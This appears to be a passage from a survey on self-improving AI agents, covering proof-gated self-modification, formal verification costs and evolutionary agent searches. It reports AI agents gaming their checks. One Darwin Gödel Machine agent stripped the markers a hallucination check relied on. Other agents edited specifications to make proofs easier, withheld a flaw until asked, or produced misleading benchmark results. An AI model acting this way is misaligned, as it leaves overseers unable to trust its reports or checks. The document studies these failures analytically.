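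A polynomial is enough because the argument only has to check proofs whose length is some power of log k, and any power of log k is eventually much smaller than k. Ignoring constants, though, (log k)¹⁶ is larger than k until k reaches about 10³³. Duclaux and colleagues do not calculate a threshold, and one calculated from this bound would be useless in practice, even if two real programs would cooperate at a far lower limit.

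The new bound also suggests a partial answer to Levine's question. The ten-line proof of Löb's theorem checks the proof of ψ only once, in line 9, so a polynomial bound on checking should make the total overhead polynomial too. With an exponent of 16, however, a starting proof of 1,000 symbols could lead to one of 10⁴⁸ symbols.

### Approving a successor on a budget

Suppose the van's parent program accepts only proofs of at most B symbols. It is considering a successor that uses the same theory T and acts on proofs of at most n symbols. The parent then doesn't need the full soundness schema. For each action b it only needs

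□ₙφ(b) → φ(b),

where φ(b) states that b gets every parcel delivered by six. T proves all of these, so Löb's theorem no longer rules out approval. It comes down to whether the parent's proof fits into B symbols. Pudlák doesn't discuss agents, so the answers below are inferences from his bounds, not results of his.

The parent has to prove at least something close to Con(n). Suppose T can easily refute φ(b) for one action, driving into the river. Trusting the successor about this action then amounts to proving T consistent, as in the unbounded case, but only for proofs of up to nearly n symbols. The lower bounds on the length of proofs of Con(n) therefore apply to the parent's proof, with slightly different numbers. Truth definitions give an upper bound on its length that is a power of n.

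A parent can therefore approve a successor with a sufficiently smaller budget. Suppose a parent needs a proof of n² symbols to trust proofs of n symbols. A parent with a budget of a million can then approve a successor with a budget of 1,000, which can approve one with 31, which can approve one with 5. If the parent needed 10n symbols instead, the budget would fall to a tenth with each rewrite. This chain resembles the ladder of theories, except that the agents lose proof length instead of axioms. It ends in practice when the budget becomes too small for proofs about ordinary deliveries.

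It is unknown whether a parent can approve a successor with an equal budget. Pudlák's lower bound of n/(log n)² does not rule this out, but his upper bound does not guarantee it, because it is a multiple of n that may well be larger than n. Duclaux and colleagues know of no result that settles whether their theory proves Con(n) in about n symbols. The outcomes of 9 of the 78 program pairings they studied depend on this, because one program has to prove, within its own limit, that the other's search of the same length will fail.

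Trusting the successor about *every* statement, and not just about deliveries, costs more. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof of at most n symbols that it will defect, and then does the opposite of what the proof says. If it finds no proof, it defects. Let d be the statement that it defects. A sound theory has no proof of d within the limit, because the program would find it and cooperate, making d false. So the program defects, and d is true. Now suppose the parent could prove □ₙd → d:

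1. By the program's code, □ₙd also implies that the program cooperates, which is ¬d.
2. The two implications together show that □ₙd is false.
3. By the code again, the program then defects, which is d.

This adds only a few short lines. Since every proof of d has more than n symbols, the parent's proof of □ₙd → d must have nearly n symbols or more. The parent can therefore barely, if at all, fully trust a successor with an equal budget, and it cannot fully trust one with a substantially larger budget.

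For statements about deliveries alone, the known bounds rule out an enormous increase in budget from parent to successor. They do not rule out a somewhat larger budget, though nothing shows that a parent could approve a successor that has one. *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* describes hypothetical programs that search the first 3↑↑↑3 theorems of their theory for one stating that the next program is safe. The number 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers of 3 more than seven trillion levels high. As on the ladder of theories, a program can approve a successor with a weaker theory but not a copy of itself. Although the search is finite, the known proofs tailored to its limit would be far too long to write down, and Löb's theorem blocks the general argument that remains.

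The parent needs a separate proof for each particular n. A single proof that agents with any budget can trust successors with the same budget would amount to proving the full soundness schema.

A successor with a stronger theory is probably harder to approve. Pudlák conjectures that if a theory S proves T consistent, no fixed power of n limits the length of T's shortest proofs that S has no contradiction of at most n symbols. Freund and Pakhomov (2017), in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, discuss the case where S is T plus the axiom that T is consistent. The conjecture is likely to be difficult to prove, because a proof would also establish P ≠ NP. If the conjecture is true, a parent could read a proof about such a successor only if the successor's budget were a tiny fraction of its own. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes a sceptic with the same problem, who trusts only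 a weak theory and wants to know whether to search for a contradiction in PA. Any proof the sceptic accepts might exclude only contradictions much shorter than the proof.

Some added axioms do not have this drawback. Pavel Hrubeš showed that, for a wide class of theories T, there is a true statement that T cannot prove, yet T has polynomial-length proofs that the theory formed by adding this statement to T contains no short contradiction.

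## What a correctness proof costs and what it leaves unproved

An agent with a proof gate must find a proof for every rewrite, which takes work even where Löb's theorem raises no difficulty. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider this requirement impractical and have their system test its rewrites instead. They argue that nobody can formally prove whether a change to an AI system will be beneficial, at least "in practice and without restrictive assumptions about the system". Their example is a coding agent built around a language model. Giving it an extra tool for running tests may help in one setup but confuse the agent in another, even though the tool looks like an obvious improvement.

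The claim that most ordinary rewrites lack a proof is plausible, but it isn't a theorem. The nearest theorem is in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, which proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and nothing else. The proof uses a candidate program whose behaviour depends on the gate's verdict, so that either verdict is wrong. But a proof gate doesn't have to accept every good rewrite, and the theorem doesn't establish the claim about ordinary rewrites. Whether most of them lack a proof depends largely on what the agent has to prove about them.

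### Three proofs about one sorting routine

Suppose the delivery van's program sorts parcels by deadline using insertion sort, which takes the parcels one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. A proposed rewrite uses merge sort, which sorts the two halves of the list separately and then merges them.

The agent might first prove that the new code matches a specification. If the input is a list a and the output is a list b of length n, the specification has two parts:

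- b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ.
- Every value occurs as often in b as in a.

The proof is by induction on the length of the list. A list with at most one entry is already sorted. For a longer list, we assume that the routine works on shorter ones, so both halves come back in order with nothing missing. Merging repeatedly moves the smaller of the two front entries to the output. That entry is no larger than any entry left in either half, so the output stays in order. Each move transfers exactly one entry, so none is lost or duplicated. This short argument covers lists of every length, and a proof checker can verify it easily.

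Proving that the new routine is faster takes more care. For 1,000 parcels, insertion sort needs up to 499,500 comparisons and merge sort at most 8,977, and both limits follow from the code. But if the list is already in order, insertion sort needs only 999 comparisons and merge sort about 5,000. The rewrite therefore improves the worst case but does worse at a depot that sends nearly sorted lists. A proof about running time in seconds also needs a model of the processor and its memory.

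Expected utility also depends on facts outside the program. If the program sorts while workers are loading the van, saving a few milliseconds won't get any parcel delivered earlier. The specification also allows parcels with equal deadlines in any order, and a new order might send the van across town twice. The agent would need axioms about loading, traffic and the lists it is likely to receive to prove Schmidhuber's target theorem.

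The agent can avoid most of this by assuming that producing the same output sooner is never worse. If it then proves that a new routine always gives the same output as the old one and never takes longer, the relaxed target theorem follows. The assumption is restrictive but reasonable for many small optimisations. The argument of Zhang, Hu and colleagues is much stronger for the rewrites their own system makes, because no one has a formal description of how a language model will use a new tool. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that the difficulty lies in learning systems that people can evaluate only through noisy observations.

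### What proofs cost when people write them

The standard example of a large verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. A kernel is the part of the system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, proved that the C code always follows an abstract specification of the kernel's behaviour. The proof is about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, roughly nine of which went into general tools. The team expected the proof for a similar new kernel to take about six person-years. Designing and writing seL4, including its specification and a prototype, took about two and a half.

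While proving that the C code matched a detailed version of the specification, the team found 160 bugs. Testing, early use and automatic code analysis had found only 16 of them.

For a self-modifying agent, the effort of repairing a proof after each change matters more than the effort of proving a finished program correct. Klein and colleagues found that small local optimisations to their verified kernel always took little effort to re-verify. A new system call that combined existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week to verify. But changing how programs reply to each other's requests took about a person-year of re-verification, although it affected less than 5% of the code, because it broke assumptions that proofs throughout the kernel relied on. Requiring this kind of proof for every rewrite would favour rewrites that leave the program's structure alone.

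Intel put a similar amount of work into verifying its Core i7 processor. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues report in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification* that the execution cluster, which carries out the computations for more than 2,700 basic operations, took about twenty person-years. Testing could not cover these operations fully, because a single operation on two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs. The team was about the size of a normal testing team, perhaps slightly larger, and its proofs replaced most of the usual tests. While designers kept changing the circuit, the team re-ran a selection of the proofs every night and all of them every week.

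Three bugs in the cluster still reached the manufactured chips, fewer than in any other cluster. None came from an invalid proof. One was missed because of a gap in the specification, and another was in logic that the team had not yet verified. In the third case, the cluster correctly followed a protocol that was itself wrong.

### Proofs written by AI

According to microkerneldude's blog post about seL4, *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), the proofs were expensive because people had written almost all of them by hand, at more than 20 lines of proof per line of C. The post proposed reducing that ratio or generating the proofs automatically.

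AI agents have made the second option practical, even though their proofs are longer. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), Kaashoek and Zeldovich report verifying xv6, a teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of code, in 102 days, including the time spent building the proof framework. The proofs run to about 1.6 million lines, or some 240 per line of code. They also cover more than the original seL4 proof did, including several processors running at once and the exact machine code. The two MIT researchers relied on a proof checker called Rocq instead of reading the proofs themselves. They designed the overall plan and many of the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

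Each time the xv6 kernel was changed and recompiled, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours. A proof check that took several hours per rewrite would be slow but usable for important changes. But the changes to xv6 were mostly bug fixes, so this doesn't show how long it would take to repair the proofs after a major redesign.

Benchmarks give a rougher picture of what models can do without such guidance. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), models had to fill gaps in programs with code and proofs. The share of tasks solved by at least one model was 82.2% in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean. GPT-5, the best single model on Verus, solved 30.9% of the Verus tasks. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust programs. Both use automatic solvers for much of the reasoning, while Lean usually requires more explicit proofs. *Automating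 Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the models could use the verifier's error messages to revise their answers a fixed number of times. These results are more than a year old, so they are a poor guide to the limits of current models.

Mathematics offers more recent evidence. Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove code correct (Computational Complexity, 2026), and it now checks proofs of famous conjectures. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) surveys 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Lean has checked versions of this proof and some of the others. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis,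 a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. The cost can be modest. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each of ten other open problems, though it did not disclose the cost of problems it failed to solve.

A system that can find such proofs would make far better suggestions than Schmidhuber's original proof searcher. But mathematicians had stated these conjectures precisely before anyone applied a model to them. A better proof searcher doesn't turn the claim "This new tool will make the agent more useful" into a mathematical statement.

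### Verified code that does the wrong thing

A verifier checks code against a specification, but it can't determine whether the specification expresses what somebody wanted. If the sorting specification omitted its second part, a verifier would correctly accept a routine that always returned an empty list, because that routine would satisfy the specification.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often something similar happens. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they reproduced an existing method for generating verified code and tested it on a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, only 5.3% contained any postcondition, a condition the output must satisfy, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined specification. The method put the expected answers into statements that Dafny assumes during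 verification and checks only when the program runs. So for most programs, Dafny had confirmed properties such as termination, but not that the answers would be right.

A postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate definition, and it can be weak even if it does refer to one, so the low figure of 1.9% does not measure how many specifications were bad. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification only requires a result of at least 0, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. Their own system, which writes the specification, the code and the proof, requires a link to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs on one set of Rust problems and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Faults in the tests or in the translation to Rust could explain some of these failures,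 but weak specifications are an obvious possible cause.

The risk grows when the system looking for the proof can also edit the statement. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark that sets the same algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean, treats the code, the specification and the proof as three separate products. Kaashoek and Zeldovich learned to keep them in separate files because, early in their project, agents changed specifications to make the proofs easier. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a project to translate large bodies of mathematics into Lean, takes a digital fingerprint of every existing statement before an agent starts work and rejects the result if any fingerprint has changed.

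Fingerprints only protect a statement that was right to begin with. Late in the xv6 project, an agent recorded in its notes that the crash-recovery theorem was useless, because it assumed that the computer restarted each time with a fresh copy of the original disk. The researchers had not read the notes in full, and the agent mentioned the problem only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

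*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a working method built around this problem. In five weeks, AI agents directed by Hickey produced a verified compiler and a chip design ready for manufacture. Hickey did not read any of the proofs. Before work starts, Hickey writes down the aim in ordinary language, and the agents look for gaps and contradictions in it. At the end, the agents restate the formal specification in simpler terms and prove that the simpler statement follows from the original. A person still has to decide whether either version describes what they wanted.

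An agent under strong pressure to pass a proof gate might also attack the proof checker. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson notes that past bugs in Lean allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and expects that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit Lean's remaining flaws. As of 20 November 2026, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean-checked proof, while several results without one had failed. The checker has thus been very reliable for ordinary mathematics, but a self-modifying agent needs it to stay reliable when the program submitting the proof gains from an error.

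### Hardware and trained networks

Every proof about a running program assumes something about the machine. The original seL4 proof assumed that the C compiler, the hardware, the assembly code and the start-up code were correct. In a later paper, *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues also proved that the compiled machine code matches the C code, which removes the need to trust the compiler.

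The xv6 proof starts from the machine code and a detailed model of the processor, but the model had a bug. In the model, one processor could accidentally restore an entry that another had just deleted from the page table, which records where each program's data is in memory. Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed this because they couldn't complete a proof, and the model's developers agreed that it was an error. An error that made the proof easier could have gone unnoticed. Their proof also assumes that the disk writes each small block of data completely or not at all, which an actual disk might not do.

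The proofs have value despite these assumptions. The seL4 project's website quotes a study of C compilers that used about six years of processor time to test CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. As of early 2011, CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which the researchers could find no wrongly translated code.

Trained neural networks are harder to verify because they usually lack a full specification. Nobody can write a formula that separates images of pedestrians from all other images, so engineers train a network to recognise them. Verification therefore focuses on narrower properties, for instance that changing every pixel of a given image by a tiny amount never changes the network's answer.

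A simple method tracks the range of values that each unit in the network can take. Suppose a unit computes max(0, 2x − y), where x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must then lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The same calculation can be repeated through the whole network, but the ranges often become too wide to prove anything. For example, if two units both output x, their difference is always 0, but their ranges show only that it lies between −0.2 and 0.2. An exact method can check each combination of zero and positive outputs separately, but 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

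In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 such units each, using a method that avoids checking most of these combinations. Later tools can prove that some image classifiers with millions of parameters withstand small changes to particular images. Neither kind of proof shows that a network will answer correctly on a new image. Large language models are also much larger than these networks, with many billions of parameters.

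An agent can still prove useful properties of the code around a network by assuming that the network may output anything. For example, it can prove that the van's program never sends a steering command that fails a fixed check, whatever the network outputs. The xv6 proof covers unverified programs in much the same way. A program in the kernel's sandbox, a restricted environment, can print anything on the screen but cannot corrupt the kernel.

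### Proofs inside self-improving systems

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a system that combines proof with other checks. Its designers specify an acceptance suite for each new capability in advance, and the capability must pass before the system can use it. Machine-checked proofs establish properties of a model of the system's safety core, including that actions cannot bypass the safety checks. These proofs don't establish that a new capability will be useful, and someone still has to make sure that the running code matches the model.

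The agent in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) rewrites its own tools and its procedure for finding proofs. It can't inflate its score by claiming false successes, because a problem counts as solved only if a trusted copy of Lean accepts the proof. Lean checks the agent's answers but not its rewrites, so a rewrite that helps the agent solve current problems may still make it worse at later ones.

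## Self-modification by variation and testing

Most recent systems that rewrite their own code rely on *variation and selection*. They produce changed copies of a program, test them and build on those that score well, without proving anything about the changes. The delivery van's program could test a new route planner this way by running it on 60 recorded delivery days. The test would need no axioms about traffic, but it would show only how the planner did on those 60 days.

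The program that changes is usually a *coding agent*. It gives a programming task to a language model, carries out the commands the model outputs, such as opening a file or running a test, and returns the results to the model. It repeats this until the model marks the task as finished. Improving a coding agent is itself a programming task, so the agent can work on its own code.

An early example, *Gödel Agent* (2024), reads and overwrites its own Python code in memory while it runs. After each round, it evaluates whether its logic has improved. The system in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), known as SICA, relies on benchmark scores instead. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), SICA tests its agents, promotes the best one to editor, has it study the record of earlier agents and propose a change, and then makes and checks the change. SICA's score rose from 17% to 53%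 on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from Python projects. But the language model had trouble generating new and workable ideas, and because each version builds on an earlier one, poor early ideas can affect the whole run.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's loop

The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues keeps an archive of every working agent, not just the best one. The archive starts with a single coding agent that uses Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing, creating or overwriting whole files. On SWE-bench, each round goes like this:

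1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed. It describes one general improvement, in the form of a feature request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a successor.
4. The successor attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. If it then scores over 40% and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140.
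5. If the successor runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive with its score.

A successor can enter the archive with a lower score than its parent, so the gate is very permissive. Scores matter mainly in the first step, where each agent gets a weight:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent has solved and n is the number of its working successors. An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor rises steeply around a score of 50%, and the second favours agents with few successors.

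For example, an agent that solves 50% of its tasks and already has four successors has a weight of 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.10. An agent that solves only 30% but has no successors has a weight of about 0.12 and is slightly more likely to be chosen. Any agent in the archive can become a parent again, however low its score, except one with a perfect score.

The agent's tools, prompts and workflow can evolve, while the language models' weights, the rule for choosing parents and the tests stay fixed. A bad rewrite can therefore ruin an agent but cannot alter the procedure that evaluates it, whereas the original Gödel machine could overwrite its own proof checker. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes more of the system editable, including the part that determines what to change.

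The separation between agents and tests has one gap. When o1 writes its request, it has access to the hidden tests for the task the parent failed, so the request could in principle reveal the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and rewrites by hand and found no sign of this.

### What the search found

On SWE-bench, 80 rounds took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. OpenHands, the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced by April 2025, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks.

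The second benchmark, Polyglot, has 225 exercises in six programming languages, most of which need only one file. With OpenAI's o3-mini attempting the tasks, the score on the 50 tasks used in the search rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $5, compared with $350 on SWE-bench.

The successful rewrites resemble changes a human engineer might make. One let the agent view selected lines of a file and replace an exact piece of text, so that it no longer had to overwrite the whole file. Others had the agent attempt a task several times, consider its earlier attempts and ask a language model to pick the best solution. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that accepted only rewrites that raised the score would have rejected them.

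Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Archive, but always the best-scoring parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Archive, but the original agent writes every rewrite | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the system barely improved, because one poor rewrite hampered all the later ones. In the third row, where the editor never improved, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. The full system gained 11 points more. Unless the difference between the two runs is luck, those 11 points come from self-improvement in the strict sense, where better agents write better rewrites.

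In the full system, 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in the version with a fixed editor, where the original agent wrote every rewrite. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there is larger than the usual variation between its runs. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs on SWE-bench, where the full system cost more than twice as much as the fixed-editor version.

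The rewrites still raised scores when the researchers swapped the language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. With o3-mini, the figures were 23.0% and 33.0%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models, but their Polyglot results hardly support this. The Polyglot score rose only from 32.0% to 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 35.6% to 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a gain of about three tasks out of 225 in each case.

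### A perfect score without a repair

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in its own agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a command and an invented result as plain text when its input was very long. For instance, it reported that all the tests had passed when it had not run any.

To detect when a model was imitating a tool, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the record whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in text written by the model, the model was imitating a tool. Each agent attempted three tasks and received a score between 0 and 2 for avoiding such imitations.

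Over 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 with genuine countermeasures. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two rewrites, but its model still invented results. The agent had stopped adding the markers the check relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the check could not detect the invented results.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents during rewriting, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible. Hiding it was not enough because the check relied on evidence produced by the program under test, and that program could rewrite the part of itself that produced the evidence. A coding benchmark is harder to defeat this way because its tests run outside the agent.

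### Choosing parents by their descendants

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that solves more coding tasks will also be better at improving itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was only 0.285 in a Darwin Gödel Machine run and 0.444 in a SICA run.

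The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by the success rate of its *clade*, which is the agent together with all its descendants. This rate is the total number of tasks they have solved divided by the total they have attempted. Suppose agent A solved 12 of 20 tasks, and its two successors solved 5 and 7 of 20. Agent B solved only 8 of 20, but its two successors solved 13 and 15 of 20. A's clade has a success rate of 24/60, or 40%, and B's has 36/60, or 60%, so B is the more promising parent.

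Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.778 between this measure and the descendants' best score, after excluding results that would have made the comparison circular. That figure gives more weight to agents with more test results. If every agent counts equally, the correlation falls to 0.512, not far above SICA's 0.444. On Polyglot, the advantage is large with either weighting.

The system draws a random number for each clade from a distribution based on its successes and failures, then chooses the clade with the highest number. A clade with few results has a wide distribution, so it is sometimes chosen even when another clade has a higher success rate. The system tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing an agent that fails its first nine tasks. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. By this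 rule, 800 tests allow about 55 agents.

Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to the true value of every clade could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that proofs use no resources, that tests are repeatable and that only the final agent matters. The actual system estimates clade values from a limited number of tests.

In the comparison, GPT-5 rewrote the agents and GPT-5-mini attempted the 60 SWE-bench tasks. All three methods started from an agent that scored 40%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% (34 tasks), the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% (32 tasks) and SICA 50.0% (30 tasks), though SICA stopped improving early because of repeated errors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead of two tasks is small. Its saving in computing time is clearer, since it used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231.

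*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) keeps this method of choosing parents but changes what the editor is given. Earlier systems based each rewrite on one failed attempt at one task. The Mendel version can also give the editor the same agent's attempts at two tasks, which helps distinguish a general weakness from a chance failure, or attempts at the same task by agents from different lineages, so that one can learn from the other.

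With the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the starting agent solved 68.3% of the same 60 SWE-bench tasks. After 200 tests and 24 rewrites, the Huxley version reached 73.3% and the Mendel version 78.3%, a difference of three tasks. On the 60-task Polyglot set, the starting agent scored 50.8%, the Huxley version 77.9% and the Mendel version 93.2%.

These scores are far above the 2025 scores, but much of the increase comes from the language model. The starting agent scored 68.3%, which is already higher than the 56.7% that the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached on those tasks with GPT-5-mini after 800 tests.

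### Evaluators that evolve and scores that stay hidden

Scientific papers can't be run against tests the way programs can. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let the evaluators evolve as well, so their archive contains both agents that do the work and agents that judge it.

The search runs in periods, each with one frozen evaluator, so that scores within a period are comparable. At the end of a period, a new evaluator can replace the old one only if it does better on a fixed set of examples whose correct answers come from outside the search, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. In some experiments, later evaluators also get credit for rejecting machine-written work that the old one had accepted.

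An evolving evaluator can also help where tests exist. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, Iacob and colleagues added an evolving code reviewer to the usual tests and used GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting. The resulting agent solved 82.1% of the tasks kept out of the search, compared with 75.0% for an agent from a Huxley-style search with a fixed evaluator. A standard agent using the same model solved 68.8% at the low setting and 83.0% at the high one, so the search raised the score about as much as the higher reasoning setting did. The evolved agent solved 85.7% at the high setting, so the two gains only partly add up.

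For paper writing, the acceptance rate rose from 21.8% with the baseline to 40.5%. This is weaker evidence, because the review panel also consisted of AI agents.

AIDE², a system from Weco AI, has a stricter test for accepting changes than the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how it rewrites an agent that does machine-learning research by trying out many versions of a program. The agent sees a public score while it works on a task, and the system then grades its finished solution on private data that the agent never sees. A rewrite replaces the current best agent only if its average private grade is higher, so an agent gains nothing by merely learning to inflate its public scores.

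In an eight-day run, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The company's research agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. All the agents under test used Gemini 3 Flash.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested the evolved agents on four outside benchmarks with 51 tasks in total. The final agent matched or beat the company's agent on all four. But on two of them, an agent from the middle of the run did better than the final one, so the last two accepted rewrites did not help on every benchmark.

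The final agent also cheated less. On a separate set of tasks, agents had to speed up small pieces of code, and the researchers checked whether the speed-up held when they inserted the code into a larger program. The starting agent produced a misleading result in 55% of 38 cases and the final agent in 32%. The gate did not measure misleading results directly, but private grading favours solutions that do more than raise the scores an agent can see.

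One change in the final agent fixed a scoring script that had marked every test case as failed whenever any one failed. The fix was legitimate, but it suggests that the agent's code could affect part of the evaluation that it was not supposed to.

The main run also doesn't show that better agents write better rewrites, because the company's own agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote all of them. When Srikanth and colleagues had an evolved agent write them instead, three runs ended at an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for three runs with the company's agent. They call the result inconclusive.

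### Scoring rewrites before running them

Testing takes most of the time and money, so several systems try to predict which rewrites are worth testing. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026), a language model compares pairs of rewrites, and only the most promising agents go on to the expensive tests. In *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026), the system predicts which tasks a rewrite will succeed on, then revises its prediction method after seeing the results. The paper reports up to 46% higher average performance than the Hyperagents system.

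*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) tests a much simpler predictor. Each run first measures 96 rewrites on 16 tasks and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula's nine inputs are the parent's score and eight numbers that summarise the text of the change. In each of the next 24 steps, the system proposes eight rewrites and tests only the one with the highest predicted score.

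The predictions correlate only weakly with the measured scores, with rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.34. Even so, the method did at least as well as Huxley-style selection with the same number of tests. With GPT-4o, its agents averaged 87.0% on 100 unseen Python problems from the HumanEval+ benchmark, compared with 85.1% for Huxley-style selection. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the averages were 86.6% and 86.5%. On 145 unseen Polyglot tasks, the new method led by 2.7 points with GPT-4o and by 1.2 with Claude.

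Each average covers twelve runs, but the 95% confidence interval for the 1.9-point lead on HumanEval+ extends from −0.9 to 4.7, so the method may have no real advantage there. It also uses about two thirds of its tests to measure the first 96 rewrites, so it would look better in a longer search that could keep using the same formula.

### How much of a gain is luck

A score on a small set of tasks is only an estimate. If an agent's true success rate is p and it attempts n randomly chosen tasks, the standard error of its score is

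√(p(1 − p)/n).

If an agent's true success rate is 50%, the standard error of its measured score is 15.8 percentage points with 10 tasks, 6.5 with 60, 3.5 with 200 and 2.2 with 500. With 60 tasks, such an agent will often score about 44% or 56%.

Choosing the best of many agents makes the problem worse, because the winner was probably lucky. Suppose 80 rewrites change nothing and every agent has a true success rate of 50%. If their errors on 60 tasks are independent, the best score will average about 66%. The search appears to have gained 16 points, but the winner should score about 50% when tested again.

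In practice the errors are not independent, because all the agents attempt the same tasks. Suppose 20 of the 60 tasks are so easy that every agent solves them, 20 are so hard that none does, and each agent has an even chance on each of the other 20. The best of 80 identical agents will then score about 59% on average. The apparent gain is smaller but still larger than one search method's lead over another in several of the comparisons above.

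Luck of this kind cannot explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench. If 80 agents each had a true success rate of 20%, the best score among them on 60 tasks would average only about 33%, even with independent errors. Testing the top agents on 140 more tasks also reduces the effect of luck. But the Huxley version's two-task lead over the Darwin version could easily be luck.

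Some systems partly correct for this. Iacob and colleagues rank agents by a cautious estimate, the 5th percentile of the success rates consistent with each agent's results. An agent that has solved 9 of 10 tasks gets about 64%, while one that has solved 48 of 60 gets about 70% and ranks higher. This protects against a few lucky tests but doesn't account for the number of agents being compared.

A hidden evaluation prevents an agent from working towards the score, but it doesn't remove the problem either, because AIDE² still picks the best of 100 agents on the same private grade. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a rewrite accepted by luck becomes the starting point for all later rewrites. Their final agent had evolved its own rule for distrusting unusually high scores when choosing among its solutions, but the rule changed none of its choices when the researchers replayed it on the outside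 benchmarks.

The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on tasks that played no part in choosing it. Several of the searches allow this comparison:

| Search and model | Score on the tasks used for selection | Score on a wider or different set |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin, o3-mini (Zhang and colleagues) | Polyglot, 50 tasks: 14.0% → 38.0% | Polyglot, all 225 tasks: 14.2% → 30.7% |
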